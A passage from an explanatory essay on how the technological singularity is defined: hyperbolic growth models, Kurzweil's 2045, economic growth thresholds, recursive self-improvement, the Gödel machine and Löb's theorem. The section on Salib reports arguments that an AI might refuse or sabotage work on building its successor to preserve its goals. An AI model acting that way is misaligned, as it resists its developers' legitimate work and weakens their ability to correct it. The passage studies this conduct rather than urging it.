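| 36 | 6.0 | 100 | 50% a year |
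| 39 | 7.0 | 1,600 | 200% a year |
| 40 | 7.4 | infinite | infinite |

The infinity comes from adding up shrinking intervals. The first doubling takes 11.7 years, and each one after that takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only 40 years in total.

The date is extremely sensitive to φ. If φ is 1.1 instead of 1.5, the modeled quantity becomes infinite after 200 years, and if it is 1.01, after 2,000. Nobody can measure the exponent for something like "knowledge" to within a few hundredths, so a date from such an equation deserves little trust unless there is a long series of numbers to fit, as there is for population, and even then the prediction may fail.

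Growth slightly faster than exponential does not have to reach infinity in finite time. Sandberg reports several cases that the roboticist Hans Moravec worked through. If X' = (1 + log X)X, then X is finite at every date, although its growth rate grows exponentially. If the logarithm is squared, X goes to infinity after about 1.6 units of time. Whether a curve is merely very steep or reaches infinity can therefore depend on a detail that no one could detect in historical data.

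Some economists reject any growth equation with φ above 1 because it implies infinite knowledge in finite time, which they consider impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty. An equation can describe growth well for a while and then stop applying as the singularity approaches, because something it left out begins to matter. This is roughly what happened with equations for population growth, which left out the possibility that people would have smaller families.

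### The speed explosion

The best-known argument that computers could cause a singularity uses the same mathematics. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published it in 1985, and Yudkowsky put it in its simplest form in 1996. In the argument, successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so the whole series fits into four years.

After ten doublings, the computers are about a thousand times faster and a day and a half remains. After twenty, two minutes remain, and the next doubling takes one minute. If V is the speed and t is the time in years, then V = 4/(4 − t), which solves V' = V²/4. Here φ is 2, so this is almost von Foerster's equation with different constants.

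The argument assumes that every step of the work speeds up along with the computers. If making each new generation of chips takes a month in a factory, however fast anyone thinks, no doubling can take less than a month, and growth levels off at about 4,000-fold a year. This growth is exponential, so it never becomes infinite in a finite time.

Solomonoff's own, more careful model starts when machines reach nearly human ability, and counts humans and machines together as one computer science community. Money buys computing power, which enlarges the community, and a larger community lowers the price of computing faster. According to Sandberg, if the original community would halve that price every four years, and annual spending at first buys enough machines to match that community, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it takes 11 years, and with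 a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait only about five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback between the size of the community and the price of computing.

### Kurzweil's 2045

Ray Kurzweil's date, the most famous, comes from a different sort of curve. In his basic model, as Sandberg describes it, technology advances in proportion to the world's knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to how fast technology advances, which gives exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds computing resources that grow exponentially by themselves, so the growth rate rises exponentially too. Sandberg wonders why those resources don't grow faster as knowledge improves. If they did, the model would have a finite-time singularity, but Kurzweil tentatively rules that out because he finds infinite information implausible.

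Kurzweil's curve therefore never reaches infinity and has no break that would single out a year, so the date has to come from a level he chose. In published answers to questions about his book, he sets the singularity in 2045 and says that the nonbiological intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that it is unclear why the singularity should happen at a factor of a billion. The number might work as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive must have happened. But Kurzweil also expects human-level machines by 2029 and dramatic events in the early 2030s, and it isn't obvious why those would not be disruptive enough.

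He has also described the event in different ways. The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as saying that humans will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. According to the publisher's description of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, people will connect their brains to AI and become a million times more intelligent. The first figure is a thousand times the second, and neither prediction is the same as building a billion times today's human intelligence in machines. Kurzweil's dates have been steadier. According to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, he still stood by them in September 2026.

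Kurzweil's forecast includes something close to the control definition, but only as a stage on the way to the singularity. Before 2045, he expects nonbiological intelligence to have "access to its own design" and to improve itself in ever faster cycles. He places the singularity later, when technical progress is so fast that unenhanced people can't follow it. Someone who uses the control definition could accept his whole forecast and still say that he dates the singularity too late.

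Kurzweil's criterion also depends on who is trying to keep up, so different dates could be right for different groups of people. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports that Silicon Valley leaders think AI already drives change faster than humans can keep up with. As early as 1998, in Hanson's discussion of Vinge, Alexander Chislenko suggested that the point of unpredictability had arrived for most people.

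Other curves give different dates. Sandberg mentions Gerald Hawkins's equation for "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thinking, which converges on 2053 and is based on five data points. Laurent Nottale and colleagues fitted an accelerating pattern to economic crises and got a date of about 2080. D. J. LePoire's study of physics found that progress had peaked around 1925, so if the singularity means the point where growth starts to slow, physics passed it long ago. Theodore Modis and Kurzweil drew opposite conclusions from the same set of turning points in evolution and history. Modis, who collected them, fitted an S-shaped curve with the present about halfway along, while Kurzweil replotted them and concluded that the rate of such shifts was doubling every decade.

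### Rates as thresholds

A rate definition specifies how fast something, usually world output, must grow, but not when that will happen.

Robin Hanson bases his definition on economic history. He found that estimates of world output over the last two million years fit a sequence of three exponential "growth modes", for hunting, farming and industry. Sandberg gives their doubling times as 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years, so each new mode was roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the one before. Each shift took less time than a single doubling in the old mode. In a 2008 article that Cunningham quotes, Hanson argued that another such shift could make the world economy double in a week to a month. He called this kind of shift a singularity, a definition that also covers the shifts to farming and industry.

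The prediction of a third shift is weak because it rests on only two past ones. The doubling time of 6.3 years for industry is also odd, since it implies growth of nearly 12 per cent a year, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson's own estimate in 2008 was about 15 years. But the modes suggest that long-run growth could have come in jumps, in which case fitting one smooth curve to all of history would be a mistake.

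In his 2021 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when economic growth crosses 20 per cent a year. At that rate, output doubles in just under four years. World output has recently grown by roughly 3 per cent a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years.

Nordhaus also asked whether the economy was heading toward a singularity. In his model, this depends on how easily information and computing can replace ordinary inputs such as labour. If replacement is easy, the fast-improving part of the economy comes to dominate and growth takes off. Otherwise, the slow-improving parts limit overall growth, however cheap computing becomes. Easy replacement should produce signs in economic statistics, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Nordhaus looked for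 several such signs, found that most were missing, and concluded that the singularity was not near. His tests are a good model of how to check a rate definition in advance, but they are worth repeating because his data predate the current generation of AI.

Tom Davidson set a higher threshold in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined "explosive growth" as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, which doubles output in a little over two and a half years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu kept the 30 per cent in 2024, but required output to exceed 130 per cent of its maximum over all previous years. This corrects a flaw in Davidson's definition, which would count a 40 per cent recovery in one year as explosive growth even if a war had just halved world output and the world was still poorer than before the war.

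Nobody has a strong reason for preferring a threshold of 20 per cent to one of 30. In the worked example with φ at 1.5, growth passes 20 per cent in year 30 and reaches 30 per cent a little over three years later, so the choice hardly matters if growth accelerates like that. It matters a lot if growth settles at 25 per cent, which would meet the lower threshold but not the higher one.

Cunningham also quotes economists who define explosive growth by the shape of the curve. Davidson and three coauthors (2026) call growth explosive if it is faster than exponential. An economy whose growth rate rose from 3 per cent to 3.1 and then 3.2 could qualify, but one that grew at a steady 35 per cent would not. World population growth was explosive in this sense before 1963, though it never reached 3 per cent a year. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two types of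 faster-than-exponential growth. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date, as in Kurzweil's model. In a "Type II" explosion, output reaches infinity, as in Solomonoff's.

### Growth without control, and control without growth

Explosive growth does not require an intelligence that improves itself. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, which Sandberg sets out, includes only ordinary humans. In it, better technology feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. The rate of population increase is then proportional to the population squared, so φ is 2 and the modelled population reaches infinity in finite time.

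Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, gives a more realistic case. His model concerns investment. People will only put a larger share of the world's capital into making more capital if they expect higher returns. With the values he used for the mid-1990s, the return that they require is

A = 1.6% / (0.5 − s)

where s is the share invested and 0.5 is the fraction of the benefit that investors keep for themselves. At his estimate for 1995, with s at 0.34, the return is 10 per cent and the economy grows by s × A, or 3.4 per cent. If s rises to 0.45, growth is over 14 per cent. At 0.49 it is 78 per cent, nearly four times Nordhaus's threshold. There are no thinking machines in the model, only investors who have found enough very profitable projects.

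Hanson argued that one new technology would probably not be enough to push the economy into its fast mode, because it would have to raise the return on the worst project that anyone funds, and so improve almost every kind of capital at once. Even free electricity would make only a small difference at first, he wrote, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. But all new technologies together might cause the shift in about a century and a half.

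Machines could also cause explosive growth without improving. If robots could build exact copies of themselves, along with the mines and power stations they need, and doubled their numbers every year, output would double every year too. This would be true even if engineers had fixed the design decades ago and no robot understood it. In a 2023 passage that Cunningham quotes, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek expected machines that "self-replicate" to raise the growth rate dramatically. They expected machines that "self-improve" to accelerate that change, but thought they might not produce it by themselves.

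An AI can also control its own augmentation while its growth slows. Suppose an AI understands its own design and plans and installs every upgrade, but each improvement is harder than the last. If its capability follows the general equation with g at 0.05 and φ at 0.5, then after 40 years it is four times as capable, and its growth rate has fallen from 5 per cent a year to 2.5. It has met the control definition throughout but has never come near a rate threshold. Whether φ is high or low in real AI research is an empirical question.

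Even a fast-improving AI might leave world output almost unchanged for some time. Its owners might keep it in one laboratory, or bottlenecks that intelligence does not remove might hold back the rest of the economy.

### Measuring a rate, and choosing what to measure

The best argument for rate definitions is that people can check them. Governments publish output figures every year, so anyone can look up whether growth passed 20 per cent. It is much harder to tell whether an AI understands itself or whether a plan was its own. The evidence would often be inside a company, and experts who saw all of it might still disagree. This is a serious weakness of the control definition, and a rate would be more useful for settling a bet or writing a contract.

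But growth can only be measured after it has happened, and the figure alone doesn't show what caused it. Kremer's large population, Hanson's investors and the copying robots could all produce the same growth rate, yet they would call for quite different responses. Someone worried about losing control of AI would learn little from the rate alone, and might learn it too late to act. In the worked example, growth passes 20 per cent ten years before the curve reaches infinity, but by then a self-improving AI could have been running for decades, or might not exist at all.

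The answer also depends on what one measures. Hanson noted in 1998 that computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century. That is about 41 per cent a year, well above Davidson's threshold for output. If the same threshold applied to computing power, the singularity would have been under way since the 1940s, which few people thought was the case.

Chislenko warned about this choice in the same 1998 discussion. He wrote that forecasters had first watched population, which followed the hyperbolic "law" for some time and then slowed. They moved on to energy consumption, which also slowed, then to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. He thought it natural that people pay most attention to the parameters "that are just about to peak", because those are the hottest trends of the day. Each time, all of history looks like a preparation for that one explosion,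 and people forget that they were just as excited about an earlier one. He compared it to calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

Von Foerster's paper fits the warning almost perfectly, since it appeared three years before population growth peaked. Such timing is to be expected because a quantity with an upper limit often follows an S-shaped curve, where the yearly increase is largest at the midpoint, just before growth begins to slow. Anyone who picks the trend with the most impressive recent gains will therefore tend to pick one near its midpoint. The warning doesn't always hold, though. Chislenko expected people to lose interest in computer memory and speed soon, and both went on growing for many years.

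He also thought that once artificial systems exceeded the natural world in size and complexity, development would shift from using up what nature had accumulated to "self-engineering". Forecasters would then have to watch entirely different factors.

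## What counts as the self that improves

The word "self-engineering" and the control definition's reference to an intelligence's *own* augmentation both suggest that the same thing does the engineering and benefits from it. But the definition also counts a successor that the intelligence builds, which is a different thing. If a better AI that an AI builds can count as its own augmentation, it isn't obvious why a better car that it builds wouldn't.

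An intelligence's "own" augmentation could mean that the improver and the improved are the same individual, or that the improved thing can take over the improver's job. These readings give different answers in most of the interesting cases, and the second matters more. Under the second reading, building a better car probably doesn't count as self-improvement, because the car won't design the next one.

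### People, uploads and programs

The student who learns statistics is the same person afterwards and will plan her next course herself, so she qualifies under both readings. Yudkowsky used a five-level scheme that separates a mind's contents from its machinery more finely, in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with Hanson collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The lowest is the "object level", a specific job such as building a bridge. Next comes knowledge, such as how gravity works, and then "metaknowledge", knowledge of how to find things out. Above these is the cognitive level, the brain's own algorithms, and at the top is whatever produced those algorithms, which for humans was natural selection. The student can improve her knowledge and metaknowledge, but not the algorithms she uses to do it.

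A person who could edit her own brain would be able to change herself at the cognitive level, and so would an upload, a human mind copied into software. In both cases, the result may not be the same person. In one of the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Vinge wrote that the persistence of identity becomes a problem when change is large or fast enough. This problem may matter more to the person than anything else about the procedure, but it hardly matters for the control definition, because she planned the change and carried it out while she was still herself.

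Editing one's only brain would be unwise, since a bad edit might leave a person unable to notice or undo the damage. An upload would do better to edit a copy, watch how it behaves, and let it take over if it does well. The improver and the improved would then be two individuals from the start, though the outcome would be much the same as if the upload had edited itself.

Most programs work this way too. An optimising compiler translates a program into faster machine code. When a programmer runs one on its own source code, it writes a new file and leaves the old compiler on the disk. Yudkowsky used this as an example of improvement that stops after one round. The compiler might become 50 per cent faster, but it would never improve itself again. It fails the control definition because it has no plan and no model of what makes it good at its job. It is irrelevant that the new file is a different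 object.

His example of genuine self-improvement is an AI whose programmers ask it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI uses such an algorithm itself and can install the improved version. The bottom level of the scheme then becomes the top one, because the AI's everyday work now produces the algorithms it thinks with. This would still be true if the improved algorithm ran in a new program on another computer.

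### Successors and copies

There is no natural point at which a modified AI model becomes a new one. Today's models consist mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If a model trains a successor from scratch, with entirely different weights, that sounds more like having a child than like self-improvement. But if the model continued its own training instead, its weights would change too, slightly after a little training and perhaps beyond recognition after a lot.

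The successor is not the same individual, so whether it counts depends on what it can do. A model that designs a better AI researcher has improved the kind of thing that does the designing, whereas one that designs a better weather forecaster has made a good tool. This test doesn't make recursion part of the definition, since the better researcher may find nothing left to improve. Bowden remarked to Good's generation that people can already make brains by having children. That doesn't count by this standard, because although a child can take over its parents' work, the parents did not plan its intelligence and wouldn't have known how.

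Many copies of a model working in a laboratory are harder to classify. One copy might clean the data while another rewrites the training code and thousands more run experiments, and together they produce the next model. No single copy has augmented itself, and perhaps none has access to the whole plan, so if anything here controls its own augmentation, it is the group.

Identical copies don't automatically make one intelligence, however. The law professor Peter Salib points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that large groups often behave in ways that don't match their members' goals, as corporations and governments do. A lot depends on who coordinates the work. If human managers choose the experiments, the planner is the company and not the copies. (How much of the work the AI must do is a separate question, which Bostrom's idea of a crossover addresses.)

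A company can remain the same legal person while it replaces every employee, building and product. It also often plans changes to itself. So it counts as a self on both readings, but rather too easily, which leads to the most awkward objection to the control definition.

### "The Singularity happened already"

In September 1998 Damien Sullivan sent the Extropians list a message headed "Singularity: been there, done that", which is included in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*. He described the Western market as an ocean of human minds that exchange thoughts and desires through language, writing and prices. Firms and larger structures form in it, do things that no person could do, and dissolve, as the organisation that put people on the Moon did. Sullivan had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. A chief executive has an ordinary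 human consciousness but makes decisions based on a superhuman amount of processing done by other people.

He concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments and beings go, "the Singularity happened already" or we are in the middle of it. He attributed this to language, money, writing and law, which let people form large, lasting firms that are flexible and "self-modifying". Vinge recalled a similar, earlier claim by a man in the audience at a 1982 AI conference, who said that one gentle version of the singularity, in which humanity and its machines become a single superorganism, had happened centuries ago.

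Applied to the control definition, the objection goes like this:

1. A large group of people with their tools can be an intelligence, because it solves problems that none of its members could solve.
2. Such groups have changed what makes them capable, by inventing things like writing, law, science and computers.
3. They made some of these changes on purpose.
4. The changes worked.
5. So an intelligence planned and carried out its own augmentation long ago.

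The first premise is plausible for a firm, which has directors, a budget and plans. Humanity as a whole has none of these. This also weakens the third premise, because nobody planned language or the price system, two of the most important items on Sullivan's list. Humanity has improved its own abilities, but mostly without an overall planner. The claim that civilisation crossed the threshold is therefore only a claim about particular firms, governments and research institutes.

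That smaller claim is still strong, and the second and fourth premises are hard to deny. Like Finney, Sullivan pointed to chip design. He doubted that anyone could build current chips without earlier ones, at least not in two years.

### Engelbart's team

Hanson had already used Engelbart's team as a counterexample in 1996, and in 2008 he used it again to argue against Yudkowsky. On 12 November that year, he asked his readers to imagine an investor reading the business plan of a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and repeat the process until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

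The next day he named Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying. In 1962 Engelbart had published a plan for using computers to augment the human intellect. He saw early on that computer tools could improve each other in unusually tight loops, and he had a good idea of what the tools would look like. In 1968 his team demonstrated a working system, which included video conferencing, to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. His team should have been the most likely to take off by improving the tools for improving tools, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

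As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically productive even at improving the tools. He doubted that sending Engelbart forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped much. Most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He then asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to do what Engelbart's team could not.

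Yudkowsky answered that the loop left out the parts of the brain that mattered, the hidden ones that come up with good sentences and arguments. Engelbart could make it easier to cut and paste text, but he couldn't rewrite those parts. If he expected his tools to make a writer 20 per cent better, but overestimated tenfold how much of writing consists of struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 per cent. Engelbart's team also depended on the rest of the world for nearly everything it used. If it produced only 1 per cent of its own technology, a 50 per cent rise in its productivity would speed up the whole process by half a per cent. Yudkowsky wrote that it would have been different if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

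Engelbart drew the boundary of the self differently from Yudkowsky. He wanted to augment people and their computers together, with the people carefully trained to work with the machines. He held to this idea for the rest of his career, and the title of a paper he presented at an IBM symposium in 2003, *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, is a fair description of recursion. By the control definition, his team has a decent claim to be a self that improves. It had a model of what made it capable, a plan and results, but it lacked access to its most important component.

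### What has stayed the same

This is also Yudkowsky's reply to the claim that humanity is already improving itself. Natural selection shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, but the brain has stayed roughly constant for the last ten thousand, while people invented farming, professions and science. He thought that inventing agriculture, and using the food to support more inventors, was different from rewriting one's own source code, and that people should admit this before arguing about whether the two would have similar effects. He allowed that some populations may have evolved more industrious habits between 1200 and 1800, but said this would have made only a few small adjustments to the brain.

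Hanson doubted that the brain deserved special treatment. He wrote that many important innovations let people deliberately change something they had previously just inherited, and asked why only changes to our mental architecture should count as recursive.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the debate, Yudkowsky proposed a test in which the improver gets a better version of its own product, to see how much faster it improves. At the time, chips took about eighteen months to double in performance. Yudkowsky guessed that this would rise to nineteen months if the engineers at Intel, the chipmaker, had to work with computers from 1998, and fall to seventeen if they received sealed computers from 2018 that revealed nothing about later technology. Now suppose the engineers are uploads, who don't just use computers but are themselves programs running on the chips they make. Chips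 that are six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast (2⁶ = 64).

The guess about Intel is shaky. Yudkowsky admitted he had never worked there, and one commenter objected that nobody could simulate the latest chips on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together. But the check itself is good, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the faster engineers are the same people as before.

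The reply also assumes that the thinking happens in the brain. In Sullivan's rough model, the brain originally thought up possibilities, evaluated them and remembered them. Paper took over much of the remembering, and computers later took over much of the evaluating, which left the brain to come up with ideas. If the thinker is the brain, paper and computer together, large parts of it have changed a great deal, and engineers changed some of them on purpose. Yudkowsky is right that the brain has stayed the same, but in this model it does a smaller and smaller share of the thinking.

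The two views are more compatible than either man's tone suggests. Groups of people have long redesigned parts of their collective machinery, but they couldn't redesign the part that comes up with the redesigns, the human brain. To exclude Engelbart's team and every firm in Sullivan's market, the control definition has to require that whatever comes up with the redesigns can also be deliberately changed. Under that requirement, a company whose researchers are people has not crossed the threshold, but it could once its ideas come from AI systems it can improve. People who learned how to redesign their own brains would cross it without any AI.

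### Improvement without a self

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks that the search for a self is a mistake. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues from the way people actually produce AI. He assumes that advances in AI will let people gradually automate and speed up every human task. Since the parts of AI research that people still do by hand are human tasks, he concludes that these advances will let people automate and speed up all of AI research.

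Drexler describes AI as many services, each with a limited job, that can improve recursively without any of them modifying itself. One service might find a better training method. That method could then be used to build a better service for designing neural networks, which could help produce better programming tools. Recursive improvement is "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". Each system stays fixed while people use it, so developers can test it thoroughly before release. A translation service, for example, doesn't need to be able to do AI research. Learning can also happen centrally, as when a developer of self-driving cars collects experience from millions of miles a day and then sends every car an upgrade.

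In 2019, Drexler could point to early examples in programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define what the programs searched through. He thought an AI that transformed itself would be strictly harder to build than a set of services like these, so it would not be on the shortest path to an intelligence explosion. He also found it hard to see what such an AI would add, since the services could include developing new services.

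His forecast has only partly held up. Developers have moved towards general-purpose models that can translate, write software and run experiments, rather than collections of specialists. But they have largely kept development separate from use. A model that helps with AI research normally works on code and experiments for the next model, and does not rewrite its own weights while doing so.

If Drexler is right, the singularity might never happen under a strict reading of the control definition. Fully automated AI research could produce systems far better than people at every task without any of those systems planning a change to itself. This is a serious problem for the strict reading, because it excludes an event very close to the one Good and Vinge had in mind.

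The other option is to treat the whole research system as the intelligence, as Sullivan did with firms. This is less of a stretch here, because the system redesigns the parts that do its thinking. Whether it meets the definition then depends on who plans the research. Drexler expects people to guide the development of applications closely, but he thinks basic research could be fast and safe with relatively little guidance. If automated services also choose the research directions, the system plans and carries out its own augmentation, and it meets the definition without being an agent in the usual sense. If people choose the directions, they have gained control over the augmentation of AI, which would also be a huge event, but not the one defined here.

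### Whether an AI would want a successor

A translation service has no stake in what replaces it, but an AI with goals of its own might. Most writers have assumed that such an AI would improve itself as soon as it could, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib argues that a more capable AI is a threat to the AI that makes it, for the same reasons that it is a threat to people. (He says that readers can take an AI's "wants" and "fears" as metaphors, as long as it acts as if it had them.)

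Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable AI with a copy of its own goal. If the goal gives each AI credit only for the clips it makes itself, the first AI has created a stronger competitor for metal. It could try to avoid this by linking both AIs to a single goal, down to the same piece of running code. Salib thinks this could fail as well, because an AI doesn't necessarily end up with the goal its programmers wrote. If training rewarded the first AI for bending metal into clips, it may have come to value the bending. The new AI might discover that casting clips is quicker, and come to value casting. It would make more paper clips, but the outcome would be disastrous by the first AI's values.

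Researchers have seen milder versions of this. Salib describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce. When the researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest.

Salib's argument applies whether or not the new AI is a separate system, because an AI that retrained itself could lose its goals just as easily as one that built a successor. Salib therefore sets aside the question of identity. Some readers of a shorter version of the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, raised the question anyway. Salib replied that if the goals did change, the new AI would not want to change back, because it would want to keep its new goals.

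Identity matters again when an AI's goal refers to itself. Salib expects such goals to be the default, since training usually has to reward an AI for what it does rather than for what happens in the wider world. Suppose the goal is to maximise the metal that "I" bend. If "I" means this running program, even an exact copy is a rival. If it means the weights, copies are allies but a retrained version is not. If it means a character that the developer carries from one model to the next, a successor might be no rival at all, and replacement would be more like growing up. So an AI's view of what it is could decide whether it welcomes its successor. Faster hardware avoids most of these problems because it doesn't change the code. Salib considers it relatively low-risk, though he thinks a large change in speed alone might produce new priorities.

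In Salib's account, whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and making sure that an improved version shares its goals. In all six possible orders, the AI pauses if it recognises the danger before it can make sure those goals are shared, and otherwise goes ahead. Salib thinks that recognising the danger is the easiest of the three, since nobody can solve a problem on purpose without seeing it first. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

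The argument depends heavily on that condition. Companies decide whether to train the next model, and they already use current models to help. An AI that objected would have to refuse or sabotage the work, and its developers might respond by training the objection out of it. Even if other AIs held back, one capable AI that didn't care about keeping its goals could go ahead. Salib responds to this last point that AIs may be better than people at making and keeping agreements not to race. But this requires a good deal of cooperation between systems that, on his own argument, have reason to fear each other.

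Like the machine that refuses to design its replacement, Salib's cautious AI would still have crossed the threshold. Its control is rather limited, though, because it can decide to become more capable but can't decide what it will want afterwards.

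## What counts as planning and carrying out one's own improvement

Salib's cautious AI would decide whether to change itself, but most programs that change themselves make no such decision. A spam filter, for example, adjusts whenever its user marks a message as junk, and no one considers that a singularity. The control definition requires a plan and the ability to carry it out, so whether a system meets it depends on how much of the change the system directs.

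### Five kinds of self-change

The table starts with the kind of change that a system directs least.

| Kind of self-change | Example | Where it fails the control definition |
|---|---|---|
| Learning within a fixed design | A spam filter that adapts to its user's mail | The learning program itself never changes, and nothing plans the learning |
| Blind search or evolution | A genetic algorithm that mutates programs and keeps the best | It has no plan and no model of what makes a program good |
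| Self-modifying code | A computer virus that rewrites itself to avoid detection | It does the same thing as before, no better |
| Self-improvement by a fixed procedure | A compiler that speeds up its own code | A programmer planned the procedure, and the compiler only follows it |
| Recursive self-improvement | A seed AI, if anyone builds one | It fails only if people or blind selection do the planning |

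In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy instead distinguishes three levels. "Self-modification" changes a program's code without improving it, as the virus does. "Self-improvement", the weak kind, makes a program better at its job but is unlikely to produce a fundamentally more capable algorithm. In "recursive self-improvement", the strong kind, the system also improves its ability to improve itself, and it may replace its algorithm with a completely different one several times.

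These levels rank changes by their results, not by who directs them. A virus carries out all of its own rewriting, yet it is on Yampolskiy's lowest level. Genetic algorithms are on the middle level, although no part of them represents what the changes are for.

Yampolskiy expects weak self-improvement to run into diminishing returns. In his version of the compiler example, the gain is perhaps 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second time and nothing after a few more rounds. He describes truly recursive systems as making improvements that grow more substantial over time. Defining them this way makes an explosion true by definition, although recursive gains can also shrink towards zero.

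He does not count a system as recursive if it only acquires more of the same hardware. It would have to engineer a faster kind of memory, for example. Under the more lenient control definition, an AI that worked out that it was limited by its memory, then bought and installed more, would meet all the conditions. A web service that automatically rents extra servers when traffic rises would not, because an engineer worked out the rule in advance.

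Yampolskiy also sketches a short proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, but then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was a step in its solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. The proof relies on two different meanings of "can". A child who can't read today can learn to read, without contradiction. It's still unclear, though, how a program could know before changing itself that the change would be an improvement.

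### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, answers this with a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. It works like this:

1. The designers write axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial software, what they know about its environment, and the rewards and costs of what it does. Since the environment may be uncertain, the axioms include the rules of probability.
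2. The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, perhaps quite badly. The other searches for proofs.
3. The proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. Each can propose a rewrite of the machine's software and try to prove that switching to it immediately has higher expected utility than leaving the software alone.
4. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

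The usual measure of utility is the expected total of all future rewards,

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

where t is the present moment, r is the reward at each moment and T is the end of the machine's life. The designers can choose another measure if they can express it formally.

Schmidhuber argues that a machine can hold a complete description of itself, including the description, without infinite memory, because a program can contain a smaller program that prints the whole. The machine can also justify a change without simulating its entire future. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, for example, it only needs to prove that the benefit outweighs the small effort of making the change.

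Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". He argues that leaving the software alone means continuing to search, and the value of continuing includes every better rewrite the search might find later. If one of those were worth waiting for, the machine couldn't prove that switching immediately was better. The result is relative to the axioms, which must be consistent, and to the proof searcher the machine started with.

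In theory, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is an almost perfect example of an intelligence that plans and carries out its own augmentation. It could even replace its utility function if it could prove that the new one was better by the standards of the old one. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a hundred-year lifetime that spends the first ten years building itself faster hardware. But he also describes an environment in which the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever. There, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, which would be an improvement by its own measure but would make it much less intelligent.

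In practice, requiring proof severely limits self-improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a testing tool for an AI that writes code. The tool may help or confuse the AI, depending on how the AI's developers trained it, and nobody can derive from axioms which will happen. People constantly adopt improvements by trying them out, without proof that they help, so Schmidhuber isn't very convincing when he argues that people couldn't do much either if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists.

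### Why a system can't simply trust its successor's proofs

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty in 2013, which remains even when proofs are easy to find. Suppose an AI takes an action only if it has proved the action safe, and it is thinking of building a more intelligent successor that follows the same policy and uses the same rules of proof. It can't check each of the successor's future actions in advance, because a successor whose every move it could predict would hardly be more intelligent. It needs a general argument:

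1. The successor will act only when it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore, the successor's actions will be safe.

The second step is the problem because the two systems share their rules of proof, so the parent would have to prove that whatever it can prove is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out for any consistent system that can handle basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. A system that could prove this statement for every P could therefore prove everything, including that 0 equals 1. The parent can accept a particular proof once it has seen it, but it can't prove in advance that the conclusions of all future proofs will be true.

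One way round this is to give the successor weaker rules, because a system can prove that certain weaker ones are consistent. The parent might start with arithmetic and a hundred extra axioms, each the claim that the system below it is consistent, and pass on one fewer every time. But the extra axioms run out after a hundred generations, and each successor can prove less mathematics than its parent, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement. Starting with infinitely many axioms doesn't help, since any descent of this kind ends after a finite number of steps.

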